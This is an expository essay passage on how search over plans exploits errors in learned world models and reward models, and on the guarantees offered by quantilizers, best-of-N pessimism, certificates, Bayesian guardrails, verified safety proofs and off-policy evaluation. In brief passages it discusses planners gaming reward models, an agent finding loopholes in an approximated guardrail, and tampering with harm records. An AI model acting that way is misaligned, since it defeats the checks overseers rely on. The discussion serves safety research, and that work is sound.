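The formal statement is that the errors on any list of plans are jointly normal, with mean zero and a covariance matrix the analyst knows. To cover every possible plan, an analyst can use a Gaussian process, which is a Gaussian random field that serves as a prior for an unknown function. A covariance function k gives the covariance between the errors on any two plans. A common choice is

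k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the plans and ℓ is the distance over which errors stay similar.

With a similar prior for the true values, matrix shrinkage gives a posterior mean for every plan, and the plan with the highest posterior mean has an expected overstatement of zero. This holds regardless of how many plans the search tried or how it picked them, because the posterior is conditioned on every score available to the search.

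The prior also lets the analyst apply test results to similar plans. Suppose clearance errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a test shows that the model overstates one route's clearance by 20 centimetres. For a route whose error has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, the expected error is then 18 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 4.4. For a route three length scales away, the correlation is about 0.01 and the test is practically useless. The correction for a distant plan therefore depends almost entirely on the variance the analyst assumed.

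If a correction assumes the same error σ for every plan, a search can exploit that by moving to plans where the real variance is larger. In an earlier example, the 1% of plans with a fast corner shared an additional error ten times the usual size. A hundred random test plans have a 37% chance of including no fast corner. An analyst who fits a single σ to a test without fast corners will shrink the estimates for plans that have them far too little.

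### Inference on winners

Economists have a method that needs the error covariance but no prior for the true values. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, assume that the estimates are unbiased and jointly normal, and that the chooser takes the highest. If the errors are independent, the winning estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate, because it must exceed that estimate to win. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed estimate would be the median of this truncated distribution. It is too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the true values are. The method also works when errors are correlated, although the cut-off point changes.

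The table applies this to a project with an estimate of $13 million and a standard error of $1 million.

| Runner-up's estimate ($ million) | Corrected estimate for the winner ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 12.0 | 12.7 |
| 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 12.9 | 6.2 |

A clear winner needs no correction. In a near tie, the winner barely passed the cut-off, which suggests that its true value is low but not how low. Andrews and his co-authors therefore recommend a hybrid estimate that stays within a wide interval around the original. For ten projects with independent errors, the hybrid estimate cannot fall more than about $3.5 million below the original.

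They applied the method to JOBSTART, an American trial of job training at 13 sites. One site, in San Jose, raised earnings over two years by more than $6,500 per person, but when the government tried to reproduce its program at 12 other sites, earnings fell by an estimated $1,135. In simulations based on the trial, the highest site estimate was typically almost $2,000 too high. But in the actual data, San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the correction changed its estimate by no more than $3. The winner's curse therefore doesn't explain the failure to reproduce the result, although this conclusion relies on partly reconstructed standard errors.

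The correction mattered more for choosing neighbourhoods where poor children later earn well. Across 50 American urban areas, the average advantage of the selected neighbourhoods fell from 12.25 to 10.27 percentiles of adult income, and the average width of the confidence interval rose from 1.13 to 3.58. Shrinkage with a normal prior estimated from the data was less reliable. In simulations, its intervals contained the true value from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

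The method requires unbiased estimates, which a learned world model doesn't provide. Like splitting the data, the method removes the effect of selecting on noise but leaves the systematic error. The line fitted to a tent-shaped drug response had no noise to remove, so its correction would be zero. The method also needs a list of options fixed in advance, but a planner doesn't have one.

### A limit on the error for every plan

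The simplest assumption is that |e(x)| ≤ ε for every plan the search could produce. The overstatement is then at most ε, by definition. For the regret, let x° be the best plan and x\* the one with the highest estimate. Since V(x°) ≤ V(x\*),

v(x°) − v(x\*) = V(x°) − V(x\*) + e(x\*) − e(x°) ≤ 2ε.

With ε = 1, a plan worth 10 might be estimated at 9, and a plan worth 8.01 at 9.01. The planner chooses the second plan and loses 1.99, so the factor of two is necessary.

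This guarantee holds for any search, however long or clever, but ε is hard to establish. If a million plans have a root-mean-square error of 0.01, one plan could have an error of 10 and the rest none. In the linear search example, the typical error was also 0.01, but ε was 1.0. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer a world model's safety.

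Testing for large errors directly doesn't help much either. If 3,000 random plans all have errors below ε, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of plans have larger errors. But in a million plans, a search could still find up to about a thousand of them. A tester can cover the gaps between tested plans by assuming that the error changes slowly from one plan to a similar one, but this requires testing a huge number of plans. With ten values for each of the twenty numbers in the driving plan from an earlier section, a full grid has 10²⁰ plans.

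Even a proven limit on the error of each prediction gives a weaker guarantee for a longer plan. Suppose that at every step, in every state, the model and reality give the same next state except with probability ε, and that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. After t steps, the two have diverged with probability at most tε, so the predicted total reward over H steps can be wrong by up to εH(H + 1)/2. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.78 out of a possible 12 over 12 steps, but 50.5 out of a possible 100 over 100 steps.

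### Small average error and good coverage

Average error is much easier to measure than the worst error, and it can support a guarantee if the planner chooses plans that resemble the data. Let p(x) be the probability of plan x in the data and π(x) the probability that the planner chooses it. Let r be the root-mean-square error on the data. The expected error of the chosen plan is

E_π[e] = E_p[(π/p) · e] ≤ √E_p[(π/p)²] · √E_p[e²] = r√C, with C = E_π[π/p].

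The first step reweights the data to match the planner's choices. The second applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root mean squares. The coverage coefficient C is 1 if the planner imitates the data, and grows as the planner concentrates on plans that are rare in the data. If the planner picks a plan that the data could never contain, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

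Suppose the data contain each of 10,000 plans equally often and r is 0.01. If a planner always takes the same plan, C is 10,000 and its expected error could be as high as 1.0. If it chooses at random among 1,000 of the plans, C is 10 and the limit is 0.032. Both limits are attainable, since all of the error could lie in exactly the plans that the planner chooses.

**Quantilizers.** MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, a planner that Jessica Taylor designed around this idea while working at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. A quantilizer ranks the plans from a base distribution, such as the things a person might do, by their estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction f. It can't choose any plan more than 1/f times as often as the base distribution does. So if plans do harm that the estimates ignore, the expected amount of that harm is at most 1/f times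 what it would be for a plan drawn from the base distribution. In the inequality above, C = 1/f.

If one human plan in 10,000 causes an accident, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of those plans causes an accident at most 1% of the time, while a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate might cause one every time. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post that restates Taylor's results, adds that no other strategy with the same estimated value has a better guarantee of this sort. Making the fraction f smaller raises the estimated value but also the possible hidden cost. If the estimates are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the base distribution's average hidden cost is 0.01, the guaranteed value is highest when f is about 3%.

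The post also explains that the guarantee fails if hidden effects aren't all costs. If some common human actions also have large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may drop those actions and keep the harmful ones, and only pure imitation is safe. If hidden losses have a known limit, ordinary maximizing may be better. The base distribution also must not already be the product of a search for high scores. A reader commenting on the post gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on test results. They may all learn to teach to the test, and picking at random from the top tenth would then give no protection.

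Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions. If a quantilizer picks each of ten successive actions from its top tenth, the whole sequence can be 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. The quantilizer has to rank whole sequences to keep the factor at ten.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the common practice of drawing N answers from a language model and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. This selects any given answer at most N times as often as the language model produces it, so C is at most N and the expected error at most r√N. The regret also depends on whether the N answers include a good one. Compared with an ideal way of answering that has coverage coefficient C, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit on the regret is roughly

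C/N + r√N,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. With C = 100 and r = 0.001, the total is 0.13 for a thousand answers, reaches its minimum of about 0.09 near 3,400, and climbs back to 0.32 for 100,000. At a million it is 1.0, which guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that the growth with √N really occurs in some cases.

Their alternative, which they call pessimism, draws answers with probability

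π(y) = p(y) · max(0, (V(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one and β sets the degree of caution. This is the exact solution to maximizing the estimated reward minus β(C − 1)/2, so it penalizes poor coverage directly. With a well-chosen β, its regret is at most about r√C, or 0.01 in the example, and generating more answers doesn't weaken the guarantee. No method can do much better. Huang and colleagues show that for any method there are cases in which the regret is at least a quarter of r√C.

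In their experiments, a small language model wrote up to 8,192 answers per question. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest of four reward models, choosing the highest-scoring answer lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring answer was slightly better, at 13.1% against 12.4% for pessimism. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but left N at its maximum. They suspect pessimism would help more on tasks that aren't simply right or wrong.

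### A certificate for world models

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) turns the coverage bound into a test that developers can run on a world model. The paper's world models generate a video of what would follow each of a robot's possible actions, and a planner uses the predicted outcomes to pick an action. The method is called CURE, for certify, upweight, rollout and explore.

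The actual difference in value between two planners is the predicted difference plus a correction for the model's errors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that correction, which gives

regret ≤ r‖α° − α‖ + (predicted value of the best action − predicted value of the planner's choice).

Here α is the ratio π/p for the planner, α° is the same ratio for a planner that always takes the best action, and ‖·‖ is a root mean square over the data. The error r leaves out any offset that all actions share. Since nobody knows the best action, CURE compares the planner with every fixed action b instead. Its certificate for b is

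predicted advantage of the planner over b − r‖α_b − α‖.

If this is above −τ for every b, then with high probability no fixed action beats the planner by more than τ, a tolerance the developer sets.

Suppose a robot can push left or right, and 5% of its recorded pushes go left. The planner always pushes left, and r is 0.02. The ratios are 1/0.05 = 20 for left and 1/0.95 = 1.05 for right, so the root mean square of their difference is √(20 + 1.05) = 4.6, and the penalty is 0.02 × 4.6 = 0.09. If the model predicts that pushing left is better by 0.15, the certificate is +0.06 and the planner passes. If only 0.5% of recorded pushes go left, and the model's prediction and average accuracy stay the same, the penalty rises to 0.28, the certificate drops to −0.13, and with a small tolerance the planner fails.

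Kim and his co-authors also computed the certificate for single decisions. In simulated tabletop pushing, 22% of decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others, on a scale where the best available action has a regret of 0 and a random action averages 1. In a simulated robot-arm task that involved contact with a block, the averages were 0.07 and 0.38. When they instead selected the 22% of pushing decisions whose videos scored best on a standard measure of image accuracy, those decisions had a higher average regret than the rest, 0.49 compared with 0.26.

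Part of the gap between 0.06 and 0.38 comes from comparing models that had good data with models that had bad data. The researchers varied how often the recorded behavior departed from a default action, from 0.5% to 25% of clips, and the certificate passed 4% of decisions at the low end and 37% at the high end. The certificate also distinguished good decisions from bad ones made by the same model, with a rank correlation of −0.40 between certificate and regret.

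When the certificate fails, CURE looks for the cause. It can give rare actions more weight in training, average more simulated videos per action, or collect new recordings where coverage is poor. With 5% departures from the default, reweighting cut regret in the pushing task from 0.25 to 0.14, but with 0.5% it made no difference. Scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 halved the reweighted model's regret at 5%, but the standard model's regret at 0.5% rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Averaged over four tasks, CURE had lower regret than every alternative, including a cautious ensemble of ten world models (0.18 against 0.24 at the 5% level).

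The certificate uses estimates of r and of the coverage ratios, so a search could still favour actions where those estimates are wrong. These experiments chose one action from a fixed set, which gives a search little room to do so. The single-decision version also compares the choice only with actions the data cover, so by itself it can't rule out that an uncovered action is much better. For the real robot videos, nobody could carry out the actions the robot had not taken, so another model estimated their outcomes.

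### What coverage costs

All these methods give up plans that are unlike the data, including good ones. In the linear search example, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of random plans gets an average estimate of 0.038 and an average true value of 0.019, so its error is tiny. The planner that followed the gradient also overestimated its plan's value by a factor of two, but that plan was worth 0.71, about 37 times the quantilizer's average.

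Less is lost if the data come from skilled people, because ordinary plans are then already good. Coverage is the wrong thing to rely on when the aim is to find something nobody has tried. If the planner always takes a plan that makes up one in a million recorded plans, √C is 1,000, and the model needs an average error below 0.0001 to guarantee an error below 0.1 on that plan.

A search can break the coverage assumption even when the average error looks normal. In the variant of the linear example where the records hardly varied in the direction of the model's error, they contained almost no plans like the chosen one, and an analyst who checked coverage would have noticed. But in 10,000 dimensions, estimating how likely a plan is under the data is itself a hard learning problem.

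### The truth is in a stated set of models

An analyst may not know which model is right but may be willing to list the possibilities in a set M. If M contains the true world, a plan's true value is at least the lowest estimate that any model in M gives it. Worst-case planning chooses the plan whose lowest estimate is highest and uses that estimate as the forecast, so the forecast never overstates the plan's true value. The chosen plan is also worth at least the lowest estimate for the best plan x°, so the regret is at most v(x°) minus the lowest estimate for x°.

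In the linear example, let M contain every model whose vector lies within a distance s of the learned one. The lowest estimate for any plan is then the learned estimate minus s. With s = 1, the set just includes the truth, and the forecast for the chosen plan is 1.41 − 1 = 0.41, below its true value of 0.71. The penalty is the same for every plan, so the choice doesn't change and the regret is still 0.29. With s = 0.5, the set excludes the truth and the forecast is 0.91, which is too high. Even s = 0.5 would have looked extremely cautious on random plans, where the typical error is 0.01. Taking the minimum over an ensemble applies the same rule to a set of five trained models, which hardly ever includes the truth.

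In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace the fixed set with a Bayesian prior over theories of the world. They want a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high. Averaging over theories could hide a high probability of harm given by a single unlikely but correct theory, so they use the highest probability that any plausible theory gives.

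A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they give an action a 0.1%, 2% and 60% chance of causing harm, respectively. The average weighted by posterior probability is 0.9%. With α = 0.05, the third theory isn't plausible, so the guardrail uses 2%. Lowering α to 0.005 makes the third theory plausible, and the guardrail then uses 60%.

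The guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability P. When the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior probability never rises on average. The chance that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δP, and if α is smaller than δP, the true theory stays on the plausible list forever. The guardrail then never understates the risk of any action, including actions found by search.

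This makes the guardrail very cautious. For 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.00005. If a theory takes 100 bits to describe and each bit halves its prior probability, α has to be about 4 × 10⁻³², so almost any theory that the data haven't flatly contradicted can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. The true theory was always one of 1,024 candidates. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent survived but earned little. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk from the most dangerous arms. With an intermediate α, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. Small risks also add up. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, which a 10% threshold would allow, the chance of at least one explosion over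 25 actions is 93%.

If no theory in the set is true, the posterior settles on those that fit the data best, at least when the observations are independent. The line fitted to the tent-shaped drug response fits better than any other line, but it recommends a useless dose. Some theories also make the same predictions for all the data so far. "Harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" are different theories that predict the same records until somebody tampers with the records. The guardrail keeps both theories on its list, so it can avoid the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

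Nobody can compute the posterior for realistic theories, so in practice a neural network would have to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues note, as an open problem, that the agent might learn to find loopholes in this estimate. A search over actions can't exploit the exact guardrail, but the network that approximates it is another learned model with its own errors.

### Proofs that a plan is safe

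In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving powerful AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee with three components: a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification. The guarantee holds "with respect to the world model", so an error in the model can make a valid proof worthless.

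Suppose a robot needs a clearance of 30 centimetres, and a verifier proves that the model predicts at least that much for the chosen route. The real clearance is the predicted clearance minus the model's error e(x), so the robot is safe only if the prediction is at least 30 + e(x). The margin above 30 centimetres has to cover the error on the chosen route, and a planner that optimizes for speed tends to choose routes where that error is larger than average.

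Suppose 1,000 shortcuts are faster than any safe route but have a true clearance of only 20 centimetres. The model's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. About 23 of the shortcuts will have a predicted clearance above 30 centimetres, and the planner will take one of them, with a correct proof. If the verifier requires a predicted clearance of 40 centimetres, the chance that any of the 1,000 passes is only 3%. But if the planner can generate a million such shortcuts, about 32 will pass.

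The size of the margin depends on what one assumes about the error. If the error is at most ε on every route, a margin of ε is enough. If the errors are normally distributed, the margin has to grow as the planner searches more routes. The coverage bound applies only to the average over the planner's choices, so it gives no guarantee for any single route. With a set of models, the verifier has to prove the plan safe in all of them.

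A developer could instead check the plan with a second model. If its errors were independent of the first model's, only about 0.5 of the 23 unsafe shortcuts would pass both checks at 30 centimetres. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, about 13 pass both, and a planner that can query both models will find them. If the two models make the same errors, all 23 pass both checks.

### Replies, and where the programmes stand

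Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They allow the guarantee to rest on a set or distribution of models, and ask that the world model overestimate the possible effects where feasible. The model only has to describe what matters for the specification. For a robot's clearance, a crude model with generous limits might be enough, and its limits are easier to check than a detailed model's predictions.

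Other defenders want the learned model to be open to analysis. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that learn a symbolic summary alongside their predictions, and cites methods for measuring the summary's error. But if the error is measured on sampled behavior, the result is an average over that behavior, and the guarantee still depends on coverage. Bengio's programme has moved towards systems that don't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts, and could serve as a guardrail for other systems.

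The largest attempt to put such proofs into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple led at first. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. According to Ammann's revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof, because general AI models had improved faster than expected. The agency also stopped counting on an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The first applications are now in cybersecurity, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

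The revised plan addresses model error in two ways. Its modelling language is meant to express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where one knows the possibilities but not their probabilities. It also calls for monitors that check, while a system is running, whether observations still agree with the model. Such a monitor could catch a wrong model after a few surprising observations, which helps if the first mistake isn't a disaster. According to the plan, as machines write more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

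The move to software makes the assumptions easier to satisfy, although ARIA gave other reasons for it. People define the rules of a programming language, so a model of those rules can be almost exact. A power grid is affected by weather, worn equipment and customers, and no one can write down a set of models certain to include the real grid.

| Assumption | What it guarantees | What could refute it |
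|---|---|---|
| Errors are normal with mean zero and a known covariance | With a correct prior, no overstatement on average; without one, an estimate for the winner of a fixed list that is too high only half the time | Measured errors that are too large, or that vary together differently than assumed |
| Every error is at most ε | Overstatement of at most ε and regret of at most 2ε | A single plan with a larger error |
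| The average error is r and the coverage coefficient is C | Expected overstatement of at most r√C | Chosen plans that are rarer in the data than assumed, or a larger average error on new data |
| The truth is in a stated set, or has positive prior probability | A worst-case forecast that is never too high, or a risk estimate that is very unlikely to be too low | Observations that every model in the set makes extremely improbable |

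## Can fresh outcomes replace assumptions about the error?

Fresh outcomes can reveal an error that every member of an ensemble makes, because the outcomes don't come from the models. Someone who carries out the chosen plan and records what happens doesn't need a covariance matrix for the errors or a count of the plans the search considered. But this can take a great many trials, and some plans are too dangerous to try even once.

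### Trying the chosen plan

Suppose someone carries out the chosen plan n times, and the outcomes vary randomly around the plan's true value with a standard deviation of 1. The average outcome estimates the true value, so subtracting that average from the model's estimate shows roughly how much the model overstated the plan's value. The 95% margin of error is 1.96/√n. A margin of 0.1 therefore requires (1.96/0.1)², or about 385 trials, and a margin of 0.05 requires four times as many. The required number of trials is the same whether the plan was one of ten or came from a gradient search in 10,000 dimensions, as long as the trials come after the choice.

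Such trials don't measure regret, because they provide no information about untried plans. Even a comparison with one default plan needs about 769 trials of each plan, since the difference between two averages has twice the variance of a single average.

When testing a plan for harm, the usual question is how many harmless trials are enough. If the plan causes harm with probability p, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials, so 3,000 harmless trials give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. If one trial causes harm, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total for the same confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million harmless trials.

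An earlier example also used 3,000 tests, but those tested random plans, and a search could still find the rare bad ones. Here every trial tests the plan that people will use. If a planner makes a new plan for each situation, each trial needs a new situation, and the result is an average over situations of that kind.

### A trial of refugee placement

In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested model-based placement in Switzerland. From 2020 to 2023, the migration agency randomly divided about 2,000 cases, each a family or a single person, into two groups. One group was recommended the canton that an algorithm chose for employment, and the other was recommended a random canton under the same quotas. Placement officers followed 97% of the recommendations without knowing which method had produced them.

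Three years after placement, at least one adult was working in 47.7% of the control cases. The share was 5.2 percentage points higher in the algorithm group, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 9.3. For individual adults, the gain was 4.6 points. An earlier Swiss estimate, based on the model's predictions for past arrivals, was a gain of 11 points.

The difference between 11 and 4.6 doesn't cleanly measure overstatement, because the earlier estimate covered refugees who arrived in 2013, when far fewer found work, and ignored the nationality quotas that applied in the trial. For 2022 and 2023 arrivals, the model in use predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months worked, and the actual gain was 3.9. For 2020 and 2021 arrivals, the model also predicted a gain, but the trial found no clear effect, probably because the pandemic had changed the labor market. So even a good trial shows a plan's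 value only under the conditions at the time. This trial also took so long that the researchers now describe the tool they tested as an early generation.

### Weighting past outcomes

If past decision-makers chose their actions at random with known probabilities, an analyst can evaluate a new planner without running a new trial. Let p(a) be the probability with which they took action a in a given situation, π(a) the probability with which the planner would take it, and y the recorded outcome. Inverse probability weighting averages

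(π(a)/p(a)) · y

over the records. If the planner always pushes left and 5% of past pushes went left, each recorded left push gets a weight of 20 and the others get zero. The estimate is unbiased because the weights exactly undo the past probabilities: Σ p(a) · (π(a)/p(a)) · v(a) = Σ π(a) · v(a).

The augmented form adds the model's estimates. For each record it calculates

V(planner's action) + (π(a)/p(a)) · (y − V(a)),

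where a planner that randomizes uses its average estimate in place of V(planner's action). The weighted part averages to minus the model's expected error on the planner's choices, so it subtracts the overstatement. The coverage bound in the previous section only limited the size of that error, whereas here the recorded outcomes measure it.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) proves that the bias of the augmented estimate equals the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the assumed probabilities. If the model overstates every value by 0.2 and the probabilities are off by 10%, the bias is 0.02. If the probabilities are right, the bias is zero, however wrong the model is. In tests on nine public data sets, the model's own estimates had a large bias. Both weighted estimates were right on average, and the augmented one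 was more precise.

The method has two further conditions. First, the analyst must fix the model and the planner without using the outcomes that will test them, as Bastani and colleagues stress in their critique of model-based evaluation. Second, every action the planner might take must have had a nonzero probability of being chosen in the past, because no record can correct the model's estimate for an action nobody ever took.

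Even a small probability makes the estimate imprecise. For a planner that always takes one particular action in each situation, Dudík and colleagues' formula for the variance of the augmented estimate, with n records and correct probabilities, is

(1/n) · [Var(v) + E(σ²/p) + E((1 − p)e²/p)].

Var(v) is the variance of the true value between situations, σ² is the variance of the outcomes due to luck, and p is the past probability of the planner's action. Without the model, v replaces e in the last term. A better model therefore makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate is valid without one. The table shows how many records a margin of 0.1 requires if σ is 1, the true value is always 2 and the model's error is always 0.5.

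| Past probability of the planner's action | Records needed, augmented | Records needed, weighting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 0.5 | 860 | 2,300 |
| 0.05 | 9,500 | 37,000 |
| 0.001 | 480,000 | 1,900,000 |

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the augmented form to sequences of decisions, where the probabilities multiply. If past behavior matched the planner's choice 5% of the time at each of ten steps, it matched the whole sequence about once in 10¹³ attempts. Language models have a similar problem, since a new model may assign high probability to answers that the old one rarely gave. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) notes that weighting can have high variance when the two models are not close.

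Weighting can make an estimate much less precise. The augmented estimate that Bansak and colleagues made from past American refugee placements had a 95% interval 28 points wide, compared with 8 points in the Swiss trial. When they treated all locations that received less than 1% of refugees as one, choosing among them at random, the interval narrowed only to 26 points.

### When nobody can measure the outcome exactly

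Essay quality can't be measured exactly, so a developer has to rely on raters or another model. Afrin and Shihab call such an outside measure an anchor. Suppose an anchor's value is v + η, where η is its error. Subtracting this value from model j's estimate gives an apparent error of eⱼ − η. The same η enters every model's apparent error, so it looks exactly like a common error. A noisy rater can thus make five models seem to share mistakes when they share none. The models' disagreement doesn't reveal this, because η doesn't affect it.

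Two anchors can solve the problem if their errors, η₁ and η₂, average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with the models' errors. Let ē be the error of the ensemble's average, with any offset removed. Then

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = E[ē²],

because all the products that involve an anchor's error average to zero. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the average of four models had a true error variance of 0.625. An anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors together gave 0.623.

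It is hard to know whether real anchors meet these conditions. If the two anchors share some noise, the method counts it as model error. It is more dangerous for the method to miss an error the models share, which happens if both anchors overrate fast corners as much as the models do, because the apparent errors are then zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge. They compared the scores of two reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the two must be a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

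Afrin and Shihab also turn the estimated variance into a certificate, an upper limit on the error of the best-scoring of K answers. They tested it on grade-school mathematics, where a match with the correct answer served as both the true value and one of the anchors. They tested two noisy anchors only in simulation. With 80 pairs of answers, the median variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. The certificate was valid but uninformative, because all 855 limits they calculated were as large as the scoring scale allowed.

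The allowance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the variance would take about 100,000 pairs. Even then, the certificate wouldn't be useful for the best of 32 answers under the same settings, because the formula's separate term for rare, large errors is 4.8 and the largest error the scale allows is 2.

Checking the selected answers directly was far more informative. With 120 test problems, it gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.0% to 15.8% for their success rate. This result applies only to the search that was tested, whereas an informative certificate would also have covered other numbers of candidates.

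### Retraining on the plans the search chose

Outcomes of chosen plans can also improve the model. The developer runs a search, carries out the plans it finds, adds the results to the training data, retrains the model and searches again. CURE, the certification method in the previous section, similarly collects new recordings where coverage is poor.

How much one outcome corrects the model depends on how the model generalizes. If a robot crashes at one fast corner and the model lowers its estimate for all fast corners, a single trial corrects thousands of plans. If the model corrects only that plan and its close neighbors, the next search finds another plan that the model overrates. Suppose the driving plans in an earlier example fall into a million equally good regions with independent normal errors, and each trial reveals the error in the region with the highest estimate. The highest remaining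 estimate is too high by 4.9 standard deviations at first, 3.7 after a hundred trials, 3.1 after a thousand and 2.3 after ten thousand.

Retraining can also remove the overstatement without improving the choice. The line fitted to a tent-shaped drug response predicted a benefit of 95 for the full dose when the peak was at 0.9. If the analyst keeps giving the full dose and refitting the line until half the data come from full-dose patients, who had no benefit, the prediction drops to 24. But any line that rises from the origin is highest at the full dose, so the analyst keeps prescribing that dose. In the linear search example, a model that changes as little as possible to fit the new outcome still ranks the same plan first. Its estimate for that plan is now correct, at 0.71, but the regret is still 0.29. To reduce the regret, the planner would have to try plans that the model ranks lower.

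Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated retraining of reward models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote new answers to 1,000 prompts, a large reward model stood in for human raters, and a small reward model was trained on the resulting preferences. The gap between the two reward models' scores shrank from round to round, but gains leveled off after three rounds and some over-optimization remained after four.

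Training on all the preferences collected so far worked best, partly because more data helps anyway. But training on only the newest preferences also beat the first round, so it matters that the data describe the language model's current answers. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was the safest choice, because a model that had already learned to exploit the reward often failed to recover. These experiments can't show what happens when human raters make a consistent mistake, which each round would teach again.

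Results with world models are less encouraging. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) ran a gradient planner's plans in a simulator and retrained the world model on the outcomes. The planner's success rate stayed at 76% on one task and 80% on another. It rose from 68% to 88% in a maze, but retraining did not reduce the gap between the planner's predicted and actual results.

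The researchers then trained the model on recorded movements that they had altered slightly to make its prediction error as large as possible. This raised success on the three tasks to 92%, 96% and 98% without any new outcomes. They suggest that the training smoothed the model's estimates, leaving fewer false peaks where a gradient search could get stuck. The method assumes that a slightly altered action leads to nearly the same result, which is reasonable for most movements but not for those made at the edge of a cliff.

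None of this shows that retraining eventually produces a model that no search can exploit. The Go program that went through nine rounds of attack and defense still lost to a new adversary.

### Choosing by test results

If a developer uses trial outcomes to choose between plans, the optimizer's curse applies again. Suppose ten equally good plans each get 385 trials and the developer picks the one with the best average. Each average has a standard error of 0.051, so the winner's average will be about 0.08 too high (1.54 × 0.051). This bias is much easier to correct than a world model's error because the noise in separate trials is independent and the developer can measure its variance. Ordinary shrinkage therefore works if the prior is reasonable.

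Safety tests have the same weakness. A planner that causes harm once in a thousand uses has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an accident. If a developer tests twenty such planners, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require about 6,000 accident-free trials per planner. Alternatively, the developer can test the selected planner again, on outcomes that played no part in its selection. Outcomes used for retraining can't be used in this test, because the new model has learned to fit them.

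### Outcomes nobody can sample

Trials work best when failures are frequent and do little harm. A simulated robot can collide with obstacles thousands of times, which is how Wang could train the collision predictor in the navigation study. But if a plan has a one in a thousand chance of permanently poisoning a city's water supply, we would expect three poisonings in 3,000 trials. Weighting past outcomes doesn't help either if nobody has carried out such a plan.

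Developers can try a smaller version of a plan or use a simulator, but they must then assume that the full plan will behave the same way. A simulator is another model, and it may leave out the same things as the world model it is supposed to check. When a plan's effects take decades to appear, people also have to decide before they see any outcomes. In these cases they must either rely on assumptions about the model's error or reject the plan.
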